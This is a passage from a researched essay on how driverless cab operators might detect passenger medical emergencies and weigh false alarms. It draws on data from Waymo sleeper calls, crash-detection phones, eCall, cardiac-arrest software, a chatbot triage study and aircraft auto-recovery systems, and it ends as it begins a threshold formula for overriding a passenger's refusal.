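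California's PAUSE Act would require a companion chatbot to display a warning when a user credibly expresses an intent to harm themselves or others, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261* (2026) would create a way to report AI safety incidents to the state's attorney general, which is useful for investigating a company but too slow to stop an attack. In Canada, a bill introduced in June would set safety requirements for chatbots and create a commission to enforce them (Government of Canada, 2026). A coalition of prosecutors is also pressing companies directly for stronger safeguards against people using AI to plan shootings, ABC News reported on 3 December (*Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence*, 2026).

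For now, the man with chest pain may have a firmer legal claim to help if he tells Waymo's support staff than if he tells a chatbot on his own phone. Waymo would probably owe him aid as a carrier. The chatbot's company has no such settled duty, although he may well have told the chatbot much more about his symptoms.

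## How well can machines recognise an emergency, and what do false alarms cost?

Unlike chatbot users who type out their symptoms, many of the passengers who worry remote staff most say nothing. They may be asleep, drunk or unconscious, and these states can look much the same on a cabin camera.

Austin's police and firefighters use the term "sleepers" for passengers who seem to be asleep in a driverless cab. TTNews reports that the city logged 99 calls about them in Waymo's first nine months there. The local ambulance commander estimates that 3% go to hospital, which would mean about three people if the estimate applies to those calls. The others could still be treated as possible heart attacks until somebody confirmed that they were breathing. Austin officials also said that San Francisco had 250 such incidents in 2025, or about five a week, but San Francisco's own officials would not disclose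 a figure.

Ditto Kasendar fell asleep in a Waymo in Los Angeles on the way home from a birthday party. A remote assistant tried repeatedly to wake him through the speakers, then called 911. Firefighters came to check on him and woke him almost an hour after his six-minute ride had ended, according to TTNews. He said the experience made him more likely to use Waymo.

Kasendar's case was a false alarm, but if his heart had stopped when the car parked, the firefighters would have arrived far too late to save him. Without CPR or a defibrillator, a person's chance of surviving a cardiac arrest falls by roughly a tenth with every minute. An operator that gives sleeping passengers plenty of time to wake up will raise fewer false alarms, but some of the few passengers who are seriously ill will die because of the delay.

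The 3% leaves out sleepers who needed help but not a hospital, such as a diabetic with low blood sugar. It may also include very drunk passengers whom crews took to hospital mostly because they had nowhere else to leave them. Even if the true share were three times as high, about nine calls in ten would still be false alarms.

### Why rare emergencies produce so many false alarms

Nearly all the sleepers are fine mainly because nearly all passengers are fine. The positive predictive value of a detector, the share of its alarms that are real, depends on three numbers:

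Positive predictive value = (p × s) ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of rides with a real emergency, s is the share of those emergencies that the detector catches, and f is the share of all other rides that it wrongly flags.

Suppose a company gives 500,000 rides a week, and passengers have emergencies on five of them. Its software catches 99% of emergencies and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other rides. (These figures are invented, though the number of rides is not far above Waymo's.) The software will almost certainly catch all five emergencies, but it will also flag about 500 passengers who are fine, so only about 1% of its alarms will be real.

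The software already catches nearly all emergencies, so improving that would hardly raise the share of alarms that are real. For half the alarms to be real, engineers would have to cut the false ones to about five a week, which means wrongly flagging one ride in 100,000 instead of one in 1,000.

Checking each alarm before calling for help would reduce needless calls. Suppose that 90% of the passengers who are fine answer when a voice asks if they are all right, and that a remote assistant can clear 90% of those who are fine but don't answer by checking the video. Suppose too that neither check wrongly clears anyone who is ill.

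| Stage | Real emergencies left | False alarms left | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software flags a passenger | 5 | 500 | 1% |
| The passenger doesn't answer a voice | 5 | 50 | 9% |
| A remote assistant looks and is still worried | 5 | 5 | 50% |

Austin's experience suggests that this is much too optimistic. Remote staff there call out to the passenger, and often look at the cabin video, before they ring 911, yet only about 3% of these 911 calls end with the passenger going to a hospital. The two checks tend to fail on the same people. A man drunk enough to sleep through a loud voice also lies slumped and motionless on the video, so looking at him adds little to what the staff already know.

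A third check would help more if it measured something different. Some family cars have a small radar that can detect the breathing of a child left on the back seat. A similar sensor in a cab could show the dispatcher whether the passenger is breathing, which is what Austin's dispatchers want to know. It could keep many sleeping passengers from being treated as possible heart attack patients, though it wouldn't rule out a stroke.

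The man with chest pain is much more likely to need an ambulance than a random sleeper, because he has described a symptom. Even so, he is probably not having a heart attack. According to American guidelines from 2021, only an estimated 5% or so of people who go to an emergency department with chest pain have a heart attack or the unstable angina that can lead to one. Doctors still want people with unexplained chest pain to call an ambulance. So an alarm can be worth raising even if it is usually wrong, but this doesn't tell us how likely an emergency has to be before an agent overrides someone's refusal.

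### Skiers and speed bumps

Phones and cars have been calling emergency services automatically for years, so there are figures on how often they are wrong. Apple added crash detection to the iPhone 14 in September 2022. The phone calls 911 if its sensors register something like a severe car crash and the owner doesn't cancel the call.

The feature raised many false alarms at ski resorts. Phones made more than 20 calls a day to dispatch centres near Colorado's resorts in the first winter, and The Colorado Sun reported that none had been for an emergency. In Summit County, Colorado, automatic alerts rose from 111 in November to 338 in December and 524 in January, according to The Denver Gazette's *Apple crash alerts from skiers frustrate 911 teams*. An official quoted in Cowboy State Daily's *Colorado 911 Centers Getting Besieged With iPhone False Alarms At Ski Resorts* (2023) explained that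 a skier could trigger an alert without falling. The phone could mistake a chairlift ride for a car journey, and then a sudden stop at the bottom of the run for a crash.

Apple had tested the feature on many real and simulated car crashes, but such tests mostly measure how many crashes the phone catches. The number of false alarms depends on what else people do with a phone in their pocket. Similarly, a cab company could train its software on videos of seizures and then find that it also flags passengers who dance in their seats.

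A dispatch supervisor in a different Summit County, in Utah, saw some value in the alerts, even though she expected 20 to 25 a day in the busy season from skiers who had fallen. In KPCW's *Apple technology helps local dispatchers handle skiing accidents* (2022), she said that most were minor but that the alerts let her connect with ski patrol when someone was badly hurt. Ski patrollers are already on the mountain, so they can check an alert with much less effort than an ambulance crew can. A cab company has few people nearby who could do the same.

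Europe's system for cars, eCall, is older and larger. The European Union has required it in all new types of car and van since 31 March 2018. The car calls the emergency number and sends its location after a serious crash, usually when an airbag inflates. People in the car can also press an SOS button. The European Emergency Number Association's *10 years of eCall in the EU* (2025) reports that in 15 countries that counted both total and false calls in 2024, 53,682 of 356,746 eCalls, or about 15%, were for real emergencies.

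The reported share of eCalls that are false varies widely between countries. None of Malta's 18 eCalls were false, compared with 98.3% of Portugal's 15,626. Differences between drivers are surely too small to explain this gap, so the countries probably count false calls in different ways. Reported rates in Germany are closer to Portugal's. Euro Security's *Automatic emergency calls keep control centres on their toes* says that control centres in Bavaria report false alarm rates of over 90% for automatic alerts, and that over 75% of about 350 eCalls in Augsburg in one year were false.

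*Spoiler Alert* (Reed, 2025), a study for the RAC Foundation, a motoring research charity, uses unpublished data from BT, the company that answers Britain's 999 calls. People pressing the button made over 85% of eCalls in 2024, and about three-quarters of those were false. Only about a third of the calls that cars made automatically were false. Causes of false calls included confusing buttons, demonstrations at car dealerships and flat batteries. A car can also set off an alert by going over a speed bump too fast.

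This is surprising, because a person in the car should know better than an airbag sensor whether there is an emergency. But a severe crash is a fairly clear physical event, and people press buttons for all sorts of reasons. A driverless cab's collision alerts may therefore be much more reliable than its SOS button, although they won't detect a heart attack or other illness.

Reed counted a call as false if BT's operators didn't connect it to an emergency service. Some people who needed help may have hung up or been unable to speak, so a few of these "false" calls could have been real. Of the calls BT did connect, over 95% went to the police and only about 2% to the ambulance service, so a genuine call didn't necessarily mean that someone was hurt.

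eCall may be worth having despite its false alarms. The RAC Foundation's *Two thirds of eCall activations are false alarms* (2025) describes a crash in Cardiff in March 2023 in which a car left the road and hit trees. Three people died and two were seriously hurt, and nobody found them for 46 hours. Reed puts the potential reduction in road deaths at 5%, and SWOV, the Dutch road safety institute, cites an estimate of 2% fewer deaths and serious injuries in the Netherlands. But after years of compulsory eCall, much less is known about how often it saves someone than about how often it raises a false alarm. The estimates of its benefits are mostly forecasts rather than counts of people saved, and the Swedish transport agency Trafikanalys (2024) found a lack of evidence-based studies of what eCall had achieved.

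### Software that listens for a stopped heart

Cardiac arrest is among the most urgent emergencies a passenger can have, yet even trained dispatchers fail to recognise up to 25% of cases during the first call, according to the 2025 review *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*. The caller may be panicking, or may describe a dying person's gasps as breathing.

Researchers in Copenhagen built software that transcribes these calls and estimates from the text whether someone's heart has stopped. It gives the dispatcher no reasons for its answer, according to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence*. The researchers first tested it on recordings of 108,607 emergency calls, of which 918 concerned a cardiac arrest.

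The software recognised 84% of the cardiac arrests, against 73% for the dispatchers who took the calls, and it was typically about ten seconds faster. But it wrongly flagged 2.7% of the other calls, while the dispatchers wrongly flagged 1.2%. As a result, about 21% of its alarms were real, compared with 33% of theirs.

One real cardiac arrest in every five flagged calls is quite good for such a rare event. It is possible only because people who ring an emergency number already think something is wrong, and even among those calls only about one in 118 was a cardiac arrest. In the invented example, only one passenger in 100,000 is in trouble. If software with the same error rates monitored the 500,000 rides, it would catch four of the five emergencies and raise about 13,500 false alarms a week. Only about one alarm in 3,000 would be real.

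Software that catches more arrests on recordings may not help dispatchers on live calls. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial that tested whether it does. The software monitored 169,049 calls and flagged 5,242, of which 654 were confirmed cardiac arrests. Dispatchers saw alerts for only a random half of the flagged calls.

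Dispatchers who saw the alert recognised 93.1% of the arrests, and those who didn't see it recognised 90.5%. The difference could be due to chance. It could also be real but hard to detect, since the trial had only about 320 arrests in each group and the dispatchers had little room to improve. The alerts may also have had little influence because seven out of eight were wrong and none came with an explanation. A dispatcher who is busy talking to a frightened caller has some reason to trust what she hears over an alert like that.

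A remote assistant at a cab company would be in a similar position, probably with less medical training. She could check an alert such as "no chest movement for 40 seconds" against the video, but "possible emergency" would leave her guessing what the software had detected.

Some designers accept more missed emergencies to get fewer false alarms. Google's Pixel Watch can call for help if it detects that the wearer's pulse has stopped. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, its developers reported that it caught about 67% of simulated cases and made roughly one mistaken emergency call per 22 years of wear. That rate is low for one person, but a million wearers would still produce about 46,000 mistaken calls a year. If they suffered cardiac arrests as often as Americans in general, about one per thousand people a year, the watch would catch fewer than 700 a year, and about 98% of its calls would be mistaken.

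### Chatbots that judge how urgent it is

The man with chest pain can describe his symptoms, so software could ask about them instead of inferring an illness from his posture. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for medical questions, in January 2026. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, published a test of it in *Nature Medicine* the next month.

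Researchers tested ChatGPT Health's advice on how soon a patient should get help. They used 60 short cases written by doctors, covering 21 areas of medicine, and varied details such as the patient's race, sex and access to care to produce 960 prompts. ChatGPT Health handled textbook emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions well. But in 52% of its answers to cases that doctors considered emergencies, it recommended something less urgent than going to hospital at once. For example, it recommended seeing a doctor within a day or two for a dangerous complication of diabetes.

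ChatGPT Health was much more likely to change its advice on borderline cases, usually towards less urgent care, when the case mentioned that friends or family thought the problem was minor. This is the finding most relevant to a cab, because passengers may play down their own symptoms, as the man in the back seat does when he says it's only heartburn. His history of reflux is evidence that he may be right, but a tool that gives too much weight to reassurance will be least reliable with passengers who refuse help.

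The test collected 960 answers, but each case appeared in 16 versions, so the 52% is based on far fewer distinct emergencies. OpenAI objected that the test didn't reflect how people normally use ChatGPT Health, and a real conversation would let it ask questions before deciding. AI models have also improved a great deal since February, so the figure may well be out of date.

Even better models will misjudge some emergencies, because people often leave out important details. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford asked 1,298 people in Britain what they would do in medical scenarios, some with help from a chatbot and some without. When given the full scenario, the chatbots named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People who consulted them named one in under 35% of cases, and chose the right level of care no more often than people without a chatbot. The models dated from 2024, but part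 of the problem was users' incomplete descriptions, which would mislead newer models too.

A cab's voice assistant should therefore ask specific questions. "Is the pain spreading to your arm or jaw?" is more useful than "How can I help?", because a passenger who thinks he has heartburn won't mention pain in his jaw unless asked.

### Who pays for a false alarm?

False alarms mostly burden emergency services. Austin's ambulance commander told the city council that calls about sleepers are "very resource-heavy", since a possible heart attack needs a fast response from staff who might be needed elsewhere. Austin's 99 calls in nine months come to fewer than three a week, which a big city can manage, but the number will grow with the fleets unless something changes.

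Small dispatch centres reach that point sooner. Summit County, Colorado, received 185 false alerts in ten days in January 2023, and dispatchers had to put other calls, including real emergencies, on hold to deal with them, according to Advisory Board (2023). The Pitkin County centre got 15 to 20 automated calls a day from four ski areas. Trina Dummer, who ran the Summit County centre, said in KUNC's *Colorado ski town emergency dispatch centers fielding dozens of automated 911 calls* (2023) that the automated calls were "absolutely diverting essential resources" from people who needed them. The Government of the Netherlands' *What happens if I accidentally call 112* warns that misdialled calls can also keep someone in real danger from getting through.

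False alarms can also make people slower to respond to the next one. In a 1995 experiment, the psychologist James Bliss and colleagues gave students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms. Depending on the group, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were real. Most students' response rates roughly matched the share of alarms that were real, so those in the 25% group ignored most of them. People who behaved this way with the invented cab detector would ignore 99 alarms out of 100.

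Emergency dispatchers can't ignore a call the way those students could, but they can add a step before sending anyone. EENA says this already happens with eCall, and that the extra filtering lengthens response times. A remote assistant who sees 500 false alerts a week may start glancing at the video for two seconds instead of twenty, without admitting it. Delhi's unanswered panic buttons may have been an extreme case of the same problem.

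A false alarm can also endanger the person it is about, particularly when it concerns a weapon, as in the toy-gun stop that NPR covered. A sleeping passenger faces a similar but smaller risk. A man who wakes to find strangers leaning over him may lash out, which is much more dangerous for him if they are armed police than if they are medics. An assistant who calls about an unresponsive passenger should therefore say plainly that she has seen no weapon or violence, if that is true.

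Kasendar paid only his $8 fare, but a passenger who goes to hospital could pay much more. FAIR Health, an American non-profit that collects insurance claims, put the average charge for an ambulance with advanced life support at about $1,300 in 2020. Insurance often covers much of it, though the federal law against surprise medical bills excludes ground ambulances. A passenger who refuses an ambulance because of its price therefore has a legitimate financial concern, even though refusing may be a bad decision for his heart.

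The cab company pays almost none of this. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told Bloomberg (republished by TTNews) that local governments are "massively subsidizing" the development of automated driving. He said companies have less incentive to act when somebody else takes on the responsibility. In a June 2025 letter to California's vehicle regulator, San Francisco's transport agency (SFMTA, 2025) listed waking sleeping passengers among the jobs that companies should promptly handle themselves. That December, it wrote that emergency responders should not have to wake sleepers who have "no need for emergency medical care".

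The city has a fair complaint, but its rule is hard to comply with, because the remote assistant calls when she can't tell who needs medical care. A fee for each false alarm might work better, because it would give companies a reason to buy breathing sensors and hire people to knock on windows. The fee should be modest, since a large one would also discourage calls about passengers who are dying. A fee of a few hundred dollars would matter to a company making thousands of false calls, but would be trivial next to the lawsuit that could follow a death.

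### Ten seconds to cancel

The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to let the person cancel the emergency call. According to MacRumors' *Apple responds to false crash detection report* (2023), an iPhone that detects a crash shows an alert for ten seconds. If the owner doesn't respond, it starts another ten-second countdown with a loud sound, then calls emergency services.

Many skiers never noticed their phones calling emergency services, because the phones were under several layers of clothing, according to 9to5Mac. Many didn't answer when dispatchers rang back, so ski patrol had to go and look. Some resorts put up signs telling visitors to update the software or switch the feature off. Apple said it had released updates to reduce false calls, but MacRumors said it was unclear whether they had worked.

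A countdown removes false alarms for people who are awake and paying attention. In a cab, that includes a passenger who is wearing headphones or ignoring the speaker because he thinks it's an advertisement. The car could flash the cabin lights, stop the music and announce that it will call an ambulance in 30 seconds unless he touches the screen. A countdown would do much less for sleeping passengers, because someone who can sleep through a remote assistant talking for an hour will also sleep through a countdown.

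Passengers can also easily cancel an alarm for the wrong reason. The man with chest pain would press the button at once because he doesn't want an ambulance. Pressing it shows that he is awake and able to use a screen, but gives very little information about his heart. If he has already told the assistant about the pain, she should treat a cancelled alarm as a refusal and keep talking to him, rather than close the case as a false alarm.

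### What police did about burglar alarms

Police departments have dealt with false burglar alarms for decades. In a guide for the US Department of Justice, Rana Sampson estimated that American police answered about 36 million burglar alarms in 2002, at a cost of $1.8 billion, and that between 94% and 98% of them were false. The usual causes were owners who forgot the code, faulty equipment and badly fitted doors.

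Some cities responded with a policy called verified response, under which police won't go to a burglar alarm until somebody has evidence of a crime. Salt Lake City adopted it in December 2000. Alarm companies had to send a private guard to look first, or have a witness at the scene. Police went to about 90% fewer alarm calls, down from more than 8,000 a year to fewer than 1,000.

That drop is less impressive than it sounds, because police were refusing to attend most alarms. False alarms continued, and private guards dealt with them instead. The change still moved the cost from taxpayers to alarm owners, gave alarm companies a reason to fix faulty sensors, and freed police for other calls.

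Seattle's police made a similar change in October 2024. They had received about 13,000 burglar alarm calls in 2023, and fewer than 4% led to an arrest or a crime report. They now want supporting evidence, such as video, sound, a witness or a person pressing a panic button. A driverless cab could meet such a standard because it already has cameras, microphones and a remote assistant who can use them.

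Verification is much harder to justify in medical emergencies. If a guard takes half an hour to check an empty shop, the owner may lose some stock, but a passenger who has stopped breathing will be dead by then. EENA also objects to verifying eCalls, because the system is most valuable when everyone in the car is unconscious and can't confirm that they need help.

A cab company could still verify the emergency first when a passenger is clearly breathing. If the video or a sensor shows steady breathing and the passenger moves when the assistant speaks, she could send a company employee to knock on the window. If she can't confirm that he is breathing, she should call 911 at once and keep trying to wake him until the ambulance arrives. She can cancel the ambulance if he sits up and talks.

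This plan requires employees who can reach the car quickly. San Francisco's dispatchers and emergency crews have waited as long as 90 minutes for company staff to reach stalled driverless cars, according to SFMTA's December letter. A sleeper with alcohol poisoning could die in that time. Operators already pay nearby gig workers to close doors passengers leave open, so they could also pay one to wake a sleeper. But many women waking alone at night would be far more frightened to find an unknown gig worker at the car door than a paramedic.

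## How do vehicles that already override the people inside them decide?

Some vehicles take over from the person at the controls, sometimes with only a second or two to spare. Unlike a cab company, which can ask a remote assistant to look before it acts, these vehicles have no human to consult. The US Air Force has software that pulls fighter jets out of dives. The aircraft electronics maker Garmin sells a system that can land a small plane by itself. Some cars stop if the driver no longer responds, and American law will eventually require new cars to detect drunk drivers. The jets have the best record of the four, partly because their designers worked hard to define when the software should do nothing.

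### Pulling a fighter jet out of a dive

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who passed out in May 2016 while turning an F-16 over Arizona at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds. A cockpit voice called "altitude" and then "pull up", and his instructor, watching from another jet, shouted at him over the radio to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up, and the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* adds that the student came round during the manoeuvre and pulled harder himself.

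The software keeps calculating the path the jet would take if it began to recover now, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. It takes over when the path, plus a safety margin, meets the ground. The same logic works for a car heading towards a wall. A car at speed v that can brake at a rate a needs v² ÷ 2a to stop. If it can brake at 8 metres per second squared and the wall is 50 metres away, it can stop from about 100 km/h. Software built this way would not take over from a driver doing 60 km/h at that point, even if he looks reckless, because he still has time to brake.

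Auto GCAS has three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* explains the reasons for this ranking, which an open-source version also uses. "Do no harm" means that the software switches itself off if its sensor data is unreliable, because wrong information about which way is up could make it pull the plane into the ground. "Do not interfere" means that it acts only when a collision is imminent.

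The engineers ranked non-interference so high because pilots had stopped relying on earlier systems, which only gave warnings. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998) wrote that so many warnings were false that pilots quickly learned to ignore them or turned the systems off. While Auto GCAS was in development, one pilot predicted that a single false "fly-up", a climb away from ground that was no threat, would probably make pilots switch it off. A nuisance activation therefore counts as a failure even if it does no immediate damage, because it could lead a pilot to switch the system off and be unprotected in a real dive months later.

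In 1995, researchers had pilots fly towards the ground at various angles and speeds, and pull up when they reached the limit of their comfort, to help decide when an automatic takeover would be a nuisance. The designers then decided that a takeover isn't a nuisance if less than 1.5 seconds remain to start a recovery, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up. The software can therefore rely largely on timing, without working out whether the pilot has fainted, become disoriented or fixed his attention on a target.

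Waiting this long seems to reduce safety only slightly. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* claims that the system can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 crashes of this kind. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) tests another design, which avoided 99.88% of simulated collisions without any nuisance activations.

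Pilots can also interrupt an Auto GCAS recovery, turn the system off, or choose a smaller safety margin for flying low. The system stays inactive during landing and mid-air refuelling, alerts the pilot when a recovery starts and ends, and records data about each one. According to Host's *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As*, it prompts the pilot first, takes over only if there is no response, and then returns control. Hobbs and colleagues report that the off switch was important in winning pilots' trust.

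Air Combat Command reports that Auto GCAS performed 1,670 automatic fly-ups over 103 test flights without a failure. AFRL credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. A Lockheed Martin executive announcing a sale to Israel said it had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The US Navy will also install it on some of its jets, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

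The system saved twelve jets in twelve years, or about one a year, in a fleet of more than 600. If each jet had made one unnecessary fly-up a year, false alarms would have outnumbered rescues by about 600 to one, and pilots would probably have turned the system off before it saved many of them.

### The pilots who let the plane land itself

Garmin's Autoland takes over for much longer. A pilot or passenger can start it by pressing one button, and it then chooses an airport, tells air traffic control in a synthetic voice what it is doing, lands and brakes to a stop. The Air Current reports that it can also start automatically after a plane has spent some time in Emergency Descent Mode, a separate feature that takes the plane to a lower altitude if cabin pressure falls too low. The inspiration was the 1999 Learjet crash that killed the golfer Payne Stewart and five others. The crew didn't get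 the oxygen they needed to stay conscious, and the plane flew on for hours with nobody able to control it.

Autoland's first real emergency was different. On 20 December 2025, two pilots were flying a Beechcraft King Air without passengers from Aspen, Colorado, when the cabin lost pressure at about 23,000 feet. They put on oxygen masks, the emergency systems engaged automatically, and the plane landed itself near Denver. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (2025) reports that neither pilot was incapacitated. According to King Air Magazine, Garmin confirmed that this was the first real emergency Autoland had handled from start to finish.

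The pilots could have switched Autoland off and flown the plane themselves. According to AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision*, the plane's operator said they deliberately left it in control, and called this "conservative judgment". The operator has an interest in making its pilots look good, but the decision makes sense because the pilots had just lost cabin pressure over mountains, and letting Autoland fly left them free to watch for other problems. Some people who could cancel an override will prefer to leave it running.

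But Autoland had started because of the pressure loss and the long descent, without checking directly whether the pilots were conscious. It then broadcast an automated radio message to controllers that the pilot was incapacitated. The mistake did little harm, since the airport would have cleared a runway anyway. A cab company could easily make the same mistake about a passenger who hears a question and doesn't bother to answer. Its staff and software should report what they observe, such as "no reply for two minutes", and leave the dispatcher to judge the cause.

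### Cars that stop when the driver doesn't respond

United Nations vehicle regulations, which apply in Europe, Japan and many other countries but not the United States, set out what a car must do if its driver stops responding. An early version covered systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver holds the wheel. If the driver let go, the car had to show a warning within 15 seconds and add a sound within 30. If he still didn't take the wheel, the system had to switch itself off within another 30 seconds. That might work on a driver who was looking at his phone, but if he was unconscious, it left nothing steering the car. A 2024 regulation on driver assistance requires the car to stop instead.

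UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that can drive themselves on motorways without the driver's constant attention. It requires a longer sequence:

1. The car monitors signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, moving his head or touching a control. If it hasn't detected at least two of these in the past 30 seconds, it gives a warning.
2. If the driver does nothing for 15 seconds, the car must ask him to take over.
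3. Within four seconds of that request, the warning must become stronger and include something he can feel, such as a vibration.
4. If he still hasn't taken over, the car brakes to a stop with its hazard lights on. It normally has to wait at least ten seconds after the request before it starts this manoeuvre.

If the warnings run their full length and the car then stops as soon as it is allowed to, about 55 seconds pass between the driver's last sign of activity and the start of braking. The car can wait that long because it is still driving itself. The Japanese coach whose driver has collapsed waits only about three seconds, because nobody is steering. A driverless cab can also keep driving safely while staff try to wake a passenger, so how long it can wait depends on the passenger's medical condition rather than the traffic.

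A driver can cancel the emergency stop by taking hold of the steering wheel, but only if the car can also confirm that he is paying attention, for example by detecting that he is looking at the road. A hand that has fallen against the wheel isn't enough, because the driver has to show that he can drive by starting to do it.

The car must also keep a record of requests to take over and of emergency stops. After stopping, it may not set off again until the driver tells it to. Mercedes-Benz's version goes further by calling for help and unlocking the doors so that rescuers can get in, which would also be sensible in a cab with an unconscious passenger.

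### Detecting drunk drivers

In 2021, the US Congress ordered the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to require new cars to have technology that passively detects an impaired driver and prevents or limits driving. This could save many lives, since crashes involving a driver over the legal alcohol limit killed 12,429 people in 2023. The final rule was originally due by November 2024, but NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a February report to Congress, gives no date for it. The agency hasn't found any commercially available product that detects alcohol impairment both passively and accurately.

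False alarms are a large part of the problem. Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year, and NHTSA warns that even technology that is 99.9% accurate could make "millions to tens of millions" of errors annually. This looks far too low, because 0.1% of 227 billion is 227 million. NHTSA doesn't explain the difference. Its figure would be about right for the first year or two of a rule, when only new cars would have the technology, because Americans buy roughly 16 million vehicles a year and own nearly 300 million.

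NHTSA's total also combines sober drivers whom the car would stop with drunk ones it would miss. The report cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020, or about one trip in 1,800. If every car had technology that was right 99.9% of the time about both drunk and sober drivers, it would miss about 127,000 drunk trips a year and block or limit about 227 million sober ones, nearly one for every licensed driver in the country. About 36% of its alarms would be real. That share is far higher than the one for Austin's sleepers, but drivers would probably not tolerate so many false alarms for long.

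NHTSA thinks that preventing or limiting a car's movement is likely to work if the car detects a drunk driver before setting off, but warns that stopping a car in its lane could have serious unintended consequences. In its January 2024 notice about a possible rule, NHTSA had already listed how the car should respond among the unsolved problems, along with telling drunkenness from drowsiness or distraction. A cab company has the same reason to act early, because an assistant that notices at the kerb that a passenger looks very ill has much easier choices than one that notices on a motorway.

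Opponents call the technology a "kill switch". In January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 against an amendment by Representative Thomas Massie to cut off money for the rule, according to Hoodline's *D.C. Pushes Car Kill Switch Plan* (2026). By July, social media posts were warning that the government would be able to turn off people's cars in 2027. *Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027* (Hughes, 2026) and Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* both reject this claim. They are right, because the law describes technology that responds to the driver's condition, not a remote switch for officials, and NHTSA hasn't proposed a rule.

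Reason Foundation's *Examining ignition kill switch mandates for technology that isn’t ready* makes a better argument, that Congress has required something that doesn't exist yet, and NHTSA's own report largely supports this. Privacy is also a fair concern. The *HALT Fact Sheet* (2026) from Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD) points out that the law doesn't authorise anyone to collect or share driver data, and says that MADD rejects any technology that gives the police access. But not authorising data collection and sharing is weaker than banning them, so a final rule should include a ban. A faulty sensor could also stop a sober woman from driving away from a violent husband, which would endanger her as much as if an official had stopped her car.

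### What the designs have in common

| System | Trigger | Warning | How to cancel | Action | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | The jet is about to run out of room to recover | Marks on the pilot's display | Interrupt the recovery, or turn the system off | Roll level, climb, return control | Data on each activation |
| Autoland | Someone presses the button, or an emergency descent goes on too long | Messages on the screens and a voice | Disconnect the autopilot | Land at a suitable airport | Flight data, and controllers' recordings of its radio calls |
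| Cars under UN Regulation No. 157 | The driver shows too few signs of being available | Alerts that get stronger | Take the wheel and pay attention | Brake to a stop | A log of requests and emergency stops |
| American drunk-driver technology | Signs of impairment, or alcohol above the legal limit | Undecided | Undecided | Prevent or limit driving | Undecided |

Auto GCAS and the cars covered by the UN rule warn first, and take over only when the person hasn't done what an alert pilot or driver would have done by then. A nervous passenger can press the Autoland button earlier than that, but a pilot can still cancel it. All three let a capable person take back control, much as the brake override on trains leaves the decision with a driver who is awake. A drunk driver can't have the same right to cancel, because his judgement is in doubt and other people could die if he is wrong.

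A cab company could copy much of this. It could warn passengers before acting, tell them when staff start and stop watching, and record why staff intervened. It could also offer something like the Air Force's adjustable safety margin by letting riders choose how soon staff check on them if they stop moving. Someone who always falls asleep on the way home might choose 10 minutes, and someone with epilepsy might choose 30 seconds.

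### Where the comparison fails

The man with chest pain has no controls, whereas a pilot who thinks Auto GCAS is wrong can interrupt it and fly the jet, and a driver can prove he is fit to drive by taking the wheel. A passenger has no task to perform in a cab, so his behavior on an ordinary ride can't prove that he is well. He can answer the assistant's questions, but good answers show only that he is thinking clearly.

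Acting at the last moment also makes much less sense for an illness. A jet in a dive is undamaged until it hits the ground, so waiting does almost no harm. In a heart attack, heart muscle dies during the wait, and there is no formula for the last safe moment to call an ambulance. If the assistant waited until the man could no longer call one himself, his heart might already have stopped. But the assistant does have several minutes to talk to him, far more time than Auto GCAS has with a pilot.

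Doing nothing when in doubt is a good rule for a jet because a trained pilot is nearly always flying it competently. Nobody in the cab is looking after the passenger, so if the camera fails while he is slumped in his seat, the operator can't switch off its monitoring and assume he is fine.

Pilots also learn how Auto GCAS works before they fly with it, while a passenger may first hear of the company's emergency policy over the cab's speaker during an emergency. Auto GCAS returns control to the pilot within seconds, with nothing lost, whereas a cab can cancel an ambulance and continue to the man's house, but his daughter will still know about his chest pain.

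The most important difference is what the person wants. A pilot who has passed out in a dive almost certainly doesn't want to hit the ground, so Auto GCAS can save him without overruling any choice he has made. It only handles people who can't act in time. The man with chest pain can act but has decided not to. He and the assistant may agree that there is a one-in-twenty chance of a heart attack and still disagree about whether that risk justifies calling an ambulance.

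## How sure should an agent be before it acts against the passenger's wishes?

Suppose the man with chest pain has a one-in-twenty chance of a heart attack. Whether that justifies calling an ambulance over his objection depends on how much good the call would do if he is ill and how much harm it would do if he isn't. Doctors face a similar problem when they treat someone who may not have the disease, and they have had a formula for it since the 1970s. A cab company needs to add a term to that formula for the passenger's refusal.

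### The threshold rule

Let p be the probability that the emergency is real. If it is, acting brings a benefit B compared with doing nothing. If it isn't, the false alarm has a cost C, which includes the crew's time, the passenger's bill and the fright. Overriding a stated wish has a further cost A, whether or not the passenger turns out to be ill. On average, acting does more good than harm when

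pB > (1 − p)C + A

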